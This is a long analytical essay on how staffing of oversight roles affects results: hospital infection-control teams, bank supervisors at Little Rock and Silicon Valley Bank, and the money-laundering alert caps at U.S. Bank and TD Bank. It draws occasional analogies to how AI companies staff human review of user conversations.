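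Providence, a large non-profit health system in the western United States, tried to work out how many infection control staff it needed from the tasks they had to do. Bartles, Dickson and Babade (2018), in *A systematic approach to quantifying infection prevention staffing and coverage needs*, listed every place the staff had to cover: 34 hospitals, 583 outpatient sites and 26 home-care and long-term care programmes. For each task, they recorded how often and in how many places staff had to do it, and how long it took. For example, if a ward inspection took two hours and 50 wards each needed one a month, inspections would take 1,200 hours a year, or about 23 hours a week.

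Adding up the tasks gave one full-time specialist per 69 beds. The existing benchmarks would have provided between 31% and 66% fewer staff than this. (The paper's abstract says that the need was 31% to 66% above the benchmarks, but one per 69 beds is about 45% above the higher benchmark and nearly three times the lower one.)

The figure of one specialist per 69 beds also includes work at outpatient sites, of which Providence had about 17 for each hospital. A hospital with no clinics would need fewer people per bed, and one with a large transplant unit might need more. Rebecca Bartles, the lead author, said in Hospital Infection Control & Prevention's *Staffing Woes* (2018) that she was not advocating one per 69 beds for other organisations. She wanted them to count their own work, because surveys of existing staffing "tell us what everybody else has always done."

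Providence's figure, like other workload estimates, does not measure how much harm the work prevented. Bartles acknowledged in the same interview that it was hard to link more staff to fewer infections. Time records showed that the specialists spent 51% of their working hours on surveillance, according to Medical Xpress' *New studies illustrate need for rigorous review of infection preventionist staffing models* (2018), although all those interviewed thought that inspecting wards and teaching other staff were more valuable. Some Providence hospitals gave the data entry to assistants so that the specialists could return to the wards.

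### A calculator instead of a ratio

Few hospitals have time to repeat Providence's count. In December 2023 the Association for Professionals in Infection Control and Epidemiology (APIC) released an online calculator that gives each hospital its own staffing recommendation.

The calculator started from one specialist per 85 beds and adjusted this for the hospital's services, such as an emergency department, a burn unit or stem cell transplants. The current test version of APIC's *Staffing Calculator* also includes questions about tuberculosis patients, building work, outpatient clinics and surveillance software. These questions address the main fault of a fixed ratio, which gives a small rural hospital the same number of specialists per bed as a transplant centre.

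The calculator's starting point of 85 is harder to defend, because APIC took it from surveys and earlier ratios, the kind of evidence that Bartles had criticised in 2018. She was by then running APIC's research centre, and she led the study that tested the calculator. The calculator's recommendations can be no better than the 85 and the size of each adjustment, neither of which came from a study like SENIC.

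That study covered 390 acute-care hospitals that used the calculator between December 2023 and June 2024. Healio's *Inadequate staffing linked to higher rates of hospital infections* (2024) reports that 79.2% had fewer specialists than the calculator recommended, 3.3% had the recommended number and 17.4% had more. The calculator recommended an average of one specialist per 65 beds, but the hospitals had one per 121. Healio calls the latter figure a mean, while CIDRAP's *Understaffed hospitals have higher rates of infection* calls it a median.

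The study then compared infections using each hospital's standardised infection ratio, which is the number of infections it recorded divided by the number expected for a hospital of its kind. Healio gives these results:

| Infection | Measure | Hospitals below the recommended staffing | Hospitals above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central-line bloodstream infection | Low infection ratio | 61.7% | 85.5% |
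| Catheter-associated urinary infection | Low infection ratio | 57.6% | 89.1% |
| *C. difficile*, a bowel infection | Low infection ratio | 41.1% | 58.2% |
| Wound infection after colon surgery | High infection ratio | 25.6% | 14.6% |

The difference was especially large for urinary catheter infections. APIC's *Hospitals that are Understaffed for Infection Prevention and Control Have Higher Rates* (2024) reports that 25% of hospitals below the recommended staffing level had high rates of these infections, compared with 7% of other hospitals.

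### Large hospitals and small ones

These gaps may have more to do with the size of the hospitals than with their infection control staff. According to CIDRAP's figures, 277 of the roughly 309 understaffed hospitals had more than 100 beds, while 51 of the roughly 68 hospitals with more staff than recommended had 100 or fewer, so the study largely compared big hospitals with small ones. Big hospitals are more likely to have burn and transplant units, whose patients catch infections easily, and the standardised ratio may not fully correct for that.

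The data are also cross-sectional. They cover staffing and infections at about the same time, so they cannot show whether infections fell after a hospital hired more infection specialists. A well-funded hospital may have plenty of both infection specialists and ward nurses, and the nurses could account for its lower infection rates.

One consideration favours the study's conclusion. Surveillance bias should have raised the recorded rates in well-staffed hospitals, but those hospitals recorded fewer infections anyway.

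APIC claims much more than the data support. Its president at the time said that the study "lays to rest any doubt" about the need for enough staff, and APIC urged the federal agency that runs Medicare to make hospitals use the calculator. The association has an obvious interest in more jobs for its members, and the study appeared in its official journal. APIC also points out that more than 85% of the respondents who thought their staffing inadequate came from hospitals that the calculator rated as understaffed. But the calculator gave that rating to 79% of all the hospitals, so the agreement is only slightly better than chance. The summary of the paper in *Closing the gap on infection prevention staffing recommendations* (2024) is more modest, and leaves the effect of staffing on patients to future research.

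The 79.2% is also a poor measure of how many hospitals are unsafe. It mostly reflects the gap between one per 65 beds and one per 121. The hospitals volunteered their data, and managers who already suspected a shortage had more reason to try the calculator.

### What other hospitals found

A hospital whose staffing changes over time is a better comparison, because its size and services stay roughly the same. Clifford, Newhart and colleagues (2022), in *Infection preventionist staffing levels and rates of 10 types of healthcare-associated infections*, followed a 528-bed teaching hospital for almost nine years while its infection control team varied between about two and eight full-time equivalents. Eight of the ten types of infection peaked when staffing and experience were lowest. The hospital also had no certified specialists and no infection control physician in those periods, so this study,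 like SENIC, cannot easily separate the effect of team size from that of expertise. Central-line infections rose when there were fewer ward nurses, even though the infection control team had grown.

Clifford and colleagues call two or three specialists "critically low" for this hospital. Two specialists for 528 beds is one per 264 beds, almost the same ratio as in SENIC's most effective programmes.

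Comparisons across European hospitals gave mixed results. *Association between infection prevention and control staffing levels and healthcare-associated infection prevalence* (Bruyneel, Byl and colleagues, 2026) found no link between staffing and the overall share of Belgian patients with infections. But after adjustment for differences between patients, hospitals with more infection control staff had about half the odds of central-line infections and 40% lower odds of urinary catheter infections. These specialists may have more effect on infections from devices because ward staff can prevent many of them by following a routine.

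Portuguese hospitals with more infection control staff had more surgical wound infections, as Malheiro, Gomes and colleagues (2024) report in *Hospital Context Determinants of Variability in Healthcare-Associated Infection Prevalence*. They suggest that larger teams found more of the infections, or that hospitals with many infections had hired more staff. But hospitals with the most infection control nurses had fewer urinary catheter infections on their medical wards.

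Expanding an infection control team can raise a hospital's recorded infection rates because the team detects more cases. Before 2022, the internal medicine ward of a Polish hospital routinely used urinary catheters but recorded no infections from them, which the infection control team took as a sign that it was missing cases. The hospital then added two physicians and a microbiologist to the team and let ward doctors diagnose hospital infections. *Effects of Expanding Infection Control Team Functions on Device-Associated HAIs* (Wałaszek, Serwacki and colleagues, 2026) found that recorded catheter infections across five wards rose from 1.4 to 3.1 per 1,000 days of catheter use, and ventilator pneumonia rose from 11.7 to 24.6 per 1,000 days on a ventilator. Doctors were also ordering about twice as many laboratory tests per admission. The researchers attribute the rise in infections to better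 surveillance, although sicker patients could explain part of it.

The existing randomised trials are too poor to settle the matter. *Effectiveness of Infection Control Teams in Reducing Healthcare-Associated Infections* reviewed nine, all of low quality. Its best estimate was a 35% reduction in infections, with a range of uncertainty from a 55% reduction to a 7% increase. The review also covers whether having a team helps, but not how large it should be.

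Together, these studies make it likely that a very small team misses infections it could have prevented, especially those from catheters and central lines. They do not show that one specialist per 69 beds is safer than one per 100.

### Why the ratio went out of date

The number of beds was a reasonable measure of the work in 1976, when most of it involved hospital inpatients. Since then, hospitals have opened clinics that need infection control but add no beds. The textbook chapter *Staffing* (Pogorzelska-Maziarz and Stone, 2014, revised 2024) also lists new diseases, new technologies, emergency planning and compulsory reporting among the reasons the job has grown.

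Compulsory reporting changed how much prevention each specialist could do. Suppose a specialist works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them on surveillance. If a new reporting rule takes another ten hours, the time left for preventing infections falls by half, while the ratio of specialists to beds stays the same. Wardon's *Infection Preventionist Staffing Levels Correlate to HAI Incidence* cites the calculator study's corresponding author as saying that short-staffed teams have time only for surveillance. A ratio of safety reviewers to chatbot users could become outdated in the same way if people began giving the model day-long tasks instead of short questions, or if a new law required a written report on every serious case.

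The benefit that SENIC measured has probably changed too. Central-line infections fell by nearly 50% and urinary catheter infections by 35% over the first decade of public reporting, according to figures cited in *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper* (Talbot, Baliga and colleagues, 2025). Hospitals have already made many of the easier improvements, so a programme that cut infections by 32% in the 1970s might prevent a smaller share today, even with more staff.

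Talbot and colleagues, writing for four American professional societies, say the number of beds is "no longer useful" as the only measure of staffing. Yet WHO kept its minimum of one specialist per 250 beds in 2016, while advising hospitals to consider one per 100. It repeated the minimum in its 2023 assessment tools for larger hospitals. A low minimum may still help in places with very few specialists. The median Belgian hospital in 2022 had only 0.83 infection control nurses per 250 beds, so more than half would have fallen below the WHO minimum if only nurses were counted.

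American hospitals staff well above that minimum but below the calculator's recommendations. APIC's 2025 survey of its members found an average of one specialist per 103 beds (Reese and Crapanzano-Sigafoos, 2026). Federal rules require an "active" infection control programme but do not define the word, and researchers still have little evidence with which to define it. Forty years after SENIC published its ratio, *Infection Preventionist and Hospital Epidemiologist Staffing in Acute Care Hospitals* (Pogorzelska-Maziarz, Monsees and colleagues, 2025) describes a lack of data on what effective staffing is.

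## Bank examiners in Little Rock and at Silicon Valley Bank

Hospital researchers have mostly had to compare hospitals that chose their own staffing. Bank supervision offers a better test of the effects of staffing. In 1983 one American regulator lost most of its supervisory staff within months because an office moved, for reasons unrelated to the institutions it supervised. Those institutions then took more risks, and more of them probably failed. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is harder to interpret, because the bank's supervisors were stretched but had already found many of its problems.

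Bank supervisors look for risks that could make a bank fail and press its managers to reduce them, while the bank's own staff watch its customers for money laundering. Supervision matters because the government insures deposits. A bank's owners keep the profit when risky loans pay off, but the insurance fund may have to cover much of the loss if the loans go badly wrong.

### How a move to Dallas emptied an office

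In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and was based in Little Rock. Texans had campaigned since the 1950s to move the headquarters to Dallas. Arkansas's members of Congress blocked the move until the state lost its most powerful senator in 1977. The national board approved it in 1983, citing Dallas's size and airport.

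The office moved that September and offered its staff meagre relocation packages. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Only two of the 11 who stayed worked in the field, and they split almost 500 S&Ls. Later in the decade, regulators considered three S&Ls per supervisor the normal maximum.

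Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) uses "examiners" for the people who resigned, but S&L examiners were a separate group who worked for the national board. They checked the accounts for rule violations and had no authority to question a loan's value or demand a correction. Supervisors judged whether an S&L was sound and pressed its directors to fix problems.

The examiners lost far fewer people, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per S&L fell by 28% in the following year while the national average held steady, and most of the remaining examinations took part of a day instead of several. In fiscal year 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share. A federal order to reduce staff at the end of 1983 also slowed the rebuilding.

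### What the S&Ls did without supervisors

Congress had recently allowed S&Ls to make more loans for commercial property and land development, which were riskier than home loans and unfamiliar to most S&L managers. Kandrac and Schlusche measured these investments as a share of assets at about 170 federally chartered S&Ls in the district and at those in the rest of the country, which followed the same rules. They then compared the changes:

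effect = change in the ninth district − change elsewhere

For example, if the risky share had risen from 10% to 16% in the district and from 7% to 8% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be five percentage points. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the influence of national events such as a fall in interest rates.

The actual estimate was also about five points, or roughly 3.5 after adjusting for local economic conditions and the S&Ls' finances. These are averages up to mid-1985, and the unadjusted gap had passed seven points by the end of that year. The district's S&Ls held 9.8% of their assets in these investments before the move, so even the lower estimate is an increase of about a third.

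S&Ls had very little money to absorb losses. By the mid-1980s, their tangible net worth (assets minus debts, excluding items such as goodwill) averaged less than 1% of assets. At that average, an S&L with $100 million in assets had under $1 million to spare, so it would become insolvent if it put an extra $5 million into risky loans and lost a fifth of it.

The district's S&Ls also grew by 15% to 21% more than others. Their reported capital improved by 0.2 to 0.4 points, which made them look safer, but only because they made more use of accounting items that regulators accepted as capital. Without those items, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets.

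To estimate how many more S&Ls failed, Kandrac and Schlusche used data from other districts to calculate how much each type of risk raised the odds of failure between 1983 and 1990. They then applied those results to the extra risk in the ninth district. They estimated that this risk raised the odds of failure by 30%, which would raise the probability from 26% to about 31%. By their estimate, that meant roughly 24 additional failures, at a cost to the deposit insurance fund of about $5.4 billion.

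They call this calculation naive, and the cost is especially uncertain. It works out to $225 million per failure, although the average federally chartered S&L in the district had only $126 million in assets in 1982. A few very large failures probably raised the average cost.

Failures in the district also cost the government 81% of the failed S&Ls' assets, compared with 36% in the next most expensive district. S&Ls that failed there had two to three times the odds of having been short of capital a year earlier, which suggests that regulators were slow to close them. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on lending, because too few S&Ls had failed before 1983 for a before-and-after comparison.

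In early 1986, the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks. The number of examinations more than tripled from 1985, and many S&Ls had their first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76%, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. Anyone simply counting cases would have seen misconduct rise sharply just as supervision returned, which is the surveillance bias described earlier.

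Risky lending stopped building up when the visiting examiners arrived, even though they did not know the local S&Ls. But oil prices also collapsed in early 1986, which would have discouraged property lending in Texas and Louisiana anyway, so the end of the episode is weaker evidence than its beginning.

### Could the Texas economy explain it?

Texas had an oil-fuelled property boom in the early 1980s, so its S&Ls might have made more risky loans even if their regulator had been fully staffed. An earlier version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), tests this by changing the comparison group. The ranges below cover estimates with and without adjustment for local conditions and the S&Ls' finances.

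| S&Ls that lost supervisors | Comparison group | Extra risky investment, in percentage points of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ninth district | All other districts | 3.3 to 5.0 |
| Whole ninth district | Neighbouring Atlanta district | 2.7 to 4.7 |
| Whole ninth district | Individually matched S&Ls elsewhere | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| Whole ninth district | Five other oil-producing states | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Arkansas only | Missouri | 4.7 to 9.1 |

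The most useful comparison is between Arkansas and Missouri, which are neighbours of similar size. Oil contributed little to either economy, yet risky lending rose much more in Arkansas, which had lost its supervisors. Within the ninth district, S&Ls in Texas did not increase their risky lending significantly more than those in the other four states, and excluding Texas barely changed the main result.

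Commercial banks provide another check. They operated in the same towns and could make the same loans, but they had different supervisors. Commercial banks in the district that resembled the S&Ls showed no significant increase in risky lending. (Kandrac and Schlusche describe these estimates as a thousand times smaller than those for S&Ls. The table seems to give them as fractions rather than percentages, which would make them about 0.3 to 0.4 points, or roughly a tenth of the effect on S&Ls.)

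The Texas economy is therefore an unlikely explanation. The remaining weakness is that there was only one move, so any other event in late 1983 that affected S&Ls across these five states, but not commercial banks, would produce the same pattern. The study also calculates its margins of error as if each county were a separate case, although one event affected them all, so the estimates are probably less precise than they look.

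The loss of staff was also extreme, since 37 of the 48 employees left and supervision nearly stopped for two years. The study can't show what would have happened if only five had left.

The Little Rock case is more relevant to regulators of AI companies than to the companies' own reviewers. S&L managers could tell that nobody was visiting them, and they changed their behaviour. A person using a chatbot to plan an attack does not know how many reviewers the company employs, so cutting reviewers would not necessarily encourage more people to attempt harm, though more harm would go unnoticed.

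### Closing offices and adding hours

Other studies examine less drastic changes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, has more than 60 field offices. It tends to close a small office when a larger one nearby has too little work, so the reason for a closure usually lies with banks other than those the small office supervised. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, used old telephone directories to trace these closures over three decades.

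CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017) reports that after a closure, the affected banks' capital fell by 3.7% relative to that of other banks in the same area. A bank with capital worth 8% of its assets would drop to about 7.7%. Capital fell because the banks had paid 10% more in dividends, not because they had suffered unusual losses. Gopalan and colleagues' estimates imply one or two additional failures a year per 1,000 banks, appearing two to three years after the closure. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC did not supervise, showed no effect.

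Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, studied office closures by three federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. Small local banks increased their lending by 6% to 10% after the office supervising them closed, and their overall risk rose by 19% to 32% of the average. Those whose supervising office closed before the 2008 financial crisis were more likely to fail during it.

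Both studies mainly measure the effect of distance. Another office took over the affected banks, and Gopalan and colleagues' strictest comparison is between banks under the same office, which share the same pool of staff. Supervisors who have to travel further probably visit less and learn less about a bank's managers and borrowers, so a regulator could weaken its monitoring by moving supervisors further from banks, even without dismissing anyone.

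Evidence on supervisors' time comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which divides its supervision among twelve regional Reserve Banks. Each gives extra attention to the largest banks in its district, but the size of those banks varies widely. In 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A bank can rank among the five largest in its district largely because of where the boundaries were drawn in the 1910s.

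In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) compared these top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks received more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Their share of bad loans was 15% to 25% lower, and their earnings were steadier. Each 20% increase in hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility. Hirtle and colleagues found no sign that the extra supervision reduced growth or profits.

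This study comes closest to showing what a moderate increase in staff time achieves. But nobody assigned the hours at random, and a bank that dominates its region may have advantages that also make it safer, which Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge they cannot fully rule out. They also had no measure of the quality of supervision or what supervisors did with the extra time.

### What supervisors missed at Silicon Valley Bank

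Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies, many of which kept far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covered. The bank had put much of this money into securities that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it was selling securities and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank. Its failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

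The Federal Reserve found in a review that its supervisory staff had shrunk by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. Staff per dollar of assets therefore fell by about 29%, although part of the growth in assets was inflation. The mismatch was worse at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisory hours fell from 2017 to 2019 while the bank was growing quickly, and fell again in 2020 during the pandemic.

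The bank's assets then tripled, from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. Most of its supervisors came from a pool that examined smaller banks, and they did not fully appreciate the danger of its concentrated deposits and its investments. They rated its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) "strong" every year from 2017 to 2021. More supervisors, or ones with experience of larger banks, might have recognised these risks sooner.

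In February 2021, Silicon Valley Bank became large enough for closer supervision, but the Federal Reserve had not prepared a new team in advance. In March, the San Francisco Reserve Bank asked for 12 more people to bring the team to 20, and it received approval in June. By December 2022, it had filled 15 of the 20 posts.

### What supervisors saw and did not stop

The new team did find serious problems. In November 2021, it told the bank that its planning for large withdrawals was inadequate, and in May 2022 it criticised the board, the risk managers and the internal auditors. On December 1, 2022, it warned senior Federal Reserve staff in a memo that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that the bank might take heavy losses if it had to sell securities to pay them.

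When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal instructions to fix a problem. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that this was about three times as many as its peers had. Only six of the findings concerned liquidity and one concerned interest-rate risk, the two risks that together caused the failure. About half concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers.

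Supervisors had several chances to act sooner:

- They noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. The bank failed before they could complete a planned downgrade.
- In late 2021, they considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. They waited until August 2022, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier.
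- That rating normally leads to an enforcement agreement. Seven months later, the agreement was still a draft passing between the San Francisco Reserve Bank, two departments of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and California's regulator.

Staff shortages may explain some of this delay, since a new team needs time to understand a bank. But supervisors also told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls their approach "too deliberative". Under the same expectations, twice as many examiners might have reported more findings and still had only a draft agreement.

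Investigators disagree about who was to blame. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, partly faulted the policies of his predecessor. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a separate investigation by the Federal Reserve's inspector general was more critical of the supervisory staff and did not blame a less assertive culture under that predecessor. The remedies in the inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) include guidance telling supervisors to assess future risks as well as current financial indicators.

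### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve Board has since made plans to cut its supervision division by 30%, from about 500 people to 350, by the end of 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, has also been losing staff.

The argument for a smaller staff is that supervisors have spent too much time on minor matters. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) says that examiners now have instructions to focus on serious threats to a bank's safety and give less priority to faults in procedures or paperwork. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) after Silicon Valley Bank's failure made a similar case, comparing recent supervision to management consulting. The mix of Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings gives this argument some support. Banks also look healthy, with more than 99% well capitalised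 at the end of 2025.

That last figure is less reassuring than it seems, because supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's capital satisfactory until it failed. It is also hard to tell in advance which faults are minor. Supervisors' findings about the bank's board and internal audit could have looked like procedural complaints, but they described managers who were not controlling the bank's risks.

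The Board's cut also differs from the loss of field staff in 1983. The twelve Reserve Banks carry out day-to-day supervision, while the Board's division oversees them and helps decide ratings and enforcement. A smaller division might speed up decisions by removing a layer of review. But if every case still needs the Board's approval, the remaining 350 people could become a bottleneck.

Staff losses at the FDIC could affect examinations more directly, because it supervises banks through its own local offices. The agency could do more of this work remotely, but Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) conclude that replacing visits with offsite supervision can make banks riskier. Replacing experienced staff would also take time, as the ninth district found when it had to rely on trainees.

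Any effect on bank failures may not appear until 2028 or 2029, if the delay is similar to the one after the OCC's office closures. The number of supervisory findings could fall much sooner, but surveillance bias makes that a poor sign of safety. Dividends, loan growth and capital without the accounting extras would give an earlier warning, since in the past cases they changed before banks began to fail.

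## Banks that limited money-laundering alerts to fit their staff

Banks have to watch their customers for money laundering, and they do it much as an AI company watches its users, with software that flags suspicious activity for staff to review. For at least five years, U.S. Bank, the country's fifth-largest, limited the number of alerts to what its investigators could handle. When staff tested cases just below the cut-off for an alert, about half led to a report to the authorities, and the bank then stopped the tests.

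### How a bank finds suspicious payments

Suppose a small clothing shop starts depositing $50,000 in cash every week and wiring it abroad the same day. The bank's software checks transactions against rules, such as one for large cash deposits followed by quick transfers, and raises an alert when one matches. An analyst then reviews the account. If the analyst finds no reasonable explanation, the bank must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, usually within 30 days. Police and prosecutors use these reports in investigations. Branch employees can also refer customers to the analysts.

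The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on U.S. Bank, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in 2018, says that a bank must assign "adequate staff" to this work, given its risks and transaction volume. Like Europe's rule for drug companies, this requirement doesn't specify a number. But FinCEN had already told banks that it considered it reckless to cap alerts to fit the size of their staff.

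### A quota of 500 alerts a month

U.S. Bank began using monitoring software called SearchSpace in 2004. One of the two kinds of check it ran with the software scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank reviewed a fixed number of the highest-scoring transactions instead of everything above a chosen level of risk. It cut this quota from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew.

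In internal memos, the bank usually justified this by saying that investigators should concentrate on the other check, a set of 22 rules called queries, which was better at finding suspicious activity. But the bank undermined that reason by also capping the six queries that raised the most alerts. For several queries on wire transfers, staff picked out a few alerts to investigate. In June 2013 the wire report listed more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

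FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes a further filter that kept the queries from flagging an account again for 90 days after an alert, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,900 alerts that were worth investigating.

For much of this period, the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32 by the Justice Department's count and 30 by FinCEN's. It paid them less than the market rate, and competitors hired some of them away.

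Managers knew about the shortage. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer in a memo that suspicious activity reports would be 47% higher that year than in 2007, and law enforcement inquiries 123% higher, while staff had grown by only 15.6%. The anti-money-laundering officer described the team as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring, but got no reply and so sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators. In July 2010, employees proposed a system for reviewing customers whose records a grand jury had demanded. The anti-money-laundering officer replied that the 340 extra alerts a month were impractical until there were staff to work on them.

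### The tests that U.S. Bank stopped

From at least 2007, the bank tested what its limits caused it to miss. Staff took a small sample of alerts that fell just below the cut-off for a query, which nobody would normally have read, and investigated them in the usual way. This is called below-threshold testing. By October 2009 they had tested 47 items, and 17 of them led to a suspicious activity report. (The officer's memo gives this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.)

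The results then got worse. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests said that, over the past year, between 30% and 80% of the tested alerts had led to a report, depending on the query. FinCEN gives the average as 50%. The committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank did not have enough investigators to read the extra alerts.

In April 2012 the bank stopped testing. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the customers the tests found would eventually cross the threshold, so investigators would get to them anyway. But in the small sample behind this claim, fewer than half had crossed. According to the Justice Department, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept revealing a problem that it lacked the resources to fix.

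A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived that July and ordered an end to the monthly quota. Staff replaced it with a threshold based on risk scores, but they set the threshold to still produce about 500 alerts a month, so the workload barely changed. The caps on queries stayed until 2014.

The OCC, which supervised the bank, had warned officials several times against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff, and had seen documents listing monthly alert targets in 2008 and 2010. In 2013, the bank executive who oversaw compliance removed all mention of the caps from a presentation to the chief executive. The OCC did not uncover the practice until February 2014, when a new examiner who had once worked at the bank began asking questions.

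### What the limits had hidden

Under a 2015 order from the OCC, U.S. Bank rechecked old transactions without the limits on alerts. Each part of this review covered six months. The review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering $719 million in transactions.

The limits on alerts accounted for 1,528 of the late reports. Another 431 concerned Western Union transfers, which the bank offered to people without accounts and did not monitor with its software. The remaining 162 involved high-risk customers and cash services. Because the bank had kept the limits for years, the total number of missed reports was probably much higher.

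The Federal Reserve (2018) lists the penalties imposed in February 2018: a $528 million forfeiture to the Justice Department, $75 million to the OCC and $185 million to FinCEN. Some payments counted towards more than one penalty, and the law firm Paul Weiss (2018) puts the total at $613 million. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. It cited the capped alerts and the shortage of staff.

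By 2018 U.S. Bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012. Its assets had grown by about a third over the same period. The new staffing level reflects what the bank thought it needed to satisfy its regulators, which may be more or less than the work required.

More investigators would not have solved every problem. Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal lending business, moved most of its more than $2 billion in revenue through U.S. Bank accounts. In 2011 the bank's software raised an alert on an account linked to Tucker's brother, and an analyst asked the branch to explain the transactions. A branch employee was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". With the 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without filing a report.

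### Why below-threshold testing is strong evidence

A below-threshold test avoids the problems, described earlier, that would make it misleading to compare banks with large and small investigation teams. The same investigators at the same bank apply the same standard to cases that the limit would have kept from them. The limit would have caused the bank to miss any harm they find, or at least to find it late.

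The result can also be turned into a staffing estimate:

missed reports = unread alerts × share of tested alerts that lead to a report

Suppose a bank reads 500 alerts a month and leaves the next 500 unread. Investigators test 50 of the unread alerts, chosen at random, and 20 lead to a report. At that rate, the bank is failing to file about 200 reports a month, although the sample is so small that the true figure could easily be anywhere from 130 to 270. If each review takes two hours, reading the other 500 alerts would take 1,000 hours a month, or about eight more investigators. Managers can then decide whether the additional reports justify hiring them.

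This calculation applies only to the group of alerts the sample came from. U.S. Bank tested items less than 10% outside the threshold, so its 50% figure does not apply to alerts much further down the list. The test also can't find harm the software doesn't check for, such as the Western Union transfers. Finding that harm requires a random sample of all activity, including activity that raised no alert.

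A suspicious activity report also records only suspicion, and many reported customers may have done nothing illegal. But the law requires banks to report suspicion, so they should still have reported each of these cases.

An AI company could run the same test by asking reviewers to read conversations that score just below its detector's threshold. It could start with a few reviewers, since U.S. Bank's warning in 2009 came from 47 cases.

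### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a proper monitoring programme. Its executives had enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to grow from year to year. The Justice Department's *Statement Of Facts* reports that the bank spent less on monitoring its American customers in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

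TD Bank avoided much of the work by leaving whole types of transaction out of its monitoring, including most checks and all domestic transfers through the main electronic payment network. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its software did not examine 92% of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. Most of that money was probably legitimate, since these transactions were a mix of lower and higher risks, but the bank had no systematic way to find the part that was not.

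TD Bank's executives knew about the U.S. Bank case. After the 2018 settlement, the executive who later became responsible for compliance with the reporting law told a committee that TD Bank tested below the threshold for every rule. But the bank had effectively stopped such testing by the start of that year because of other priorities and limited resources. From 2018 to 2022, it tested only one of about 40 rules.

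Limited staff also influenced which rules the bank was willing to change. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a review of the list of high-risk countries used to monitor cash withdrawals. Adding all the missing countries would have raised the number of alerts by more than 250%. For its high-risk country rules, management approved only changes that would leave the number of false alarms the same or lower it. (TD Bank admitted the facts in its guilty plea, but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.)

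Even with alerts limited, analysts could not keep up. The bank had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018, and during its backlogs it filed over 6,000 late reports covering more than $500 million. When a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering proposed looking for ways to reduce "review or investigative rigor".

As analysts worked through the alerts, they found more accounts that the bank needed to close, which created a second backlog. Until about the summer of 2019, one employee reviewed all requests to close retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers the bank had already judged too risky to keep received more than $5 billion in accounts that were waiting to be closed.

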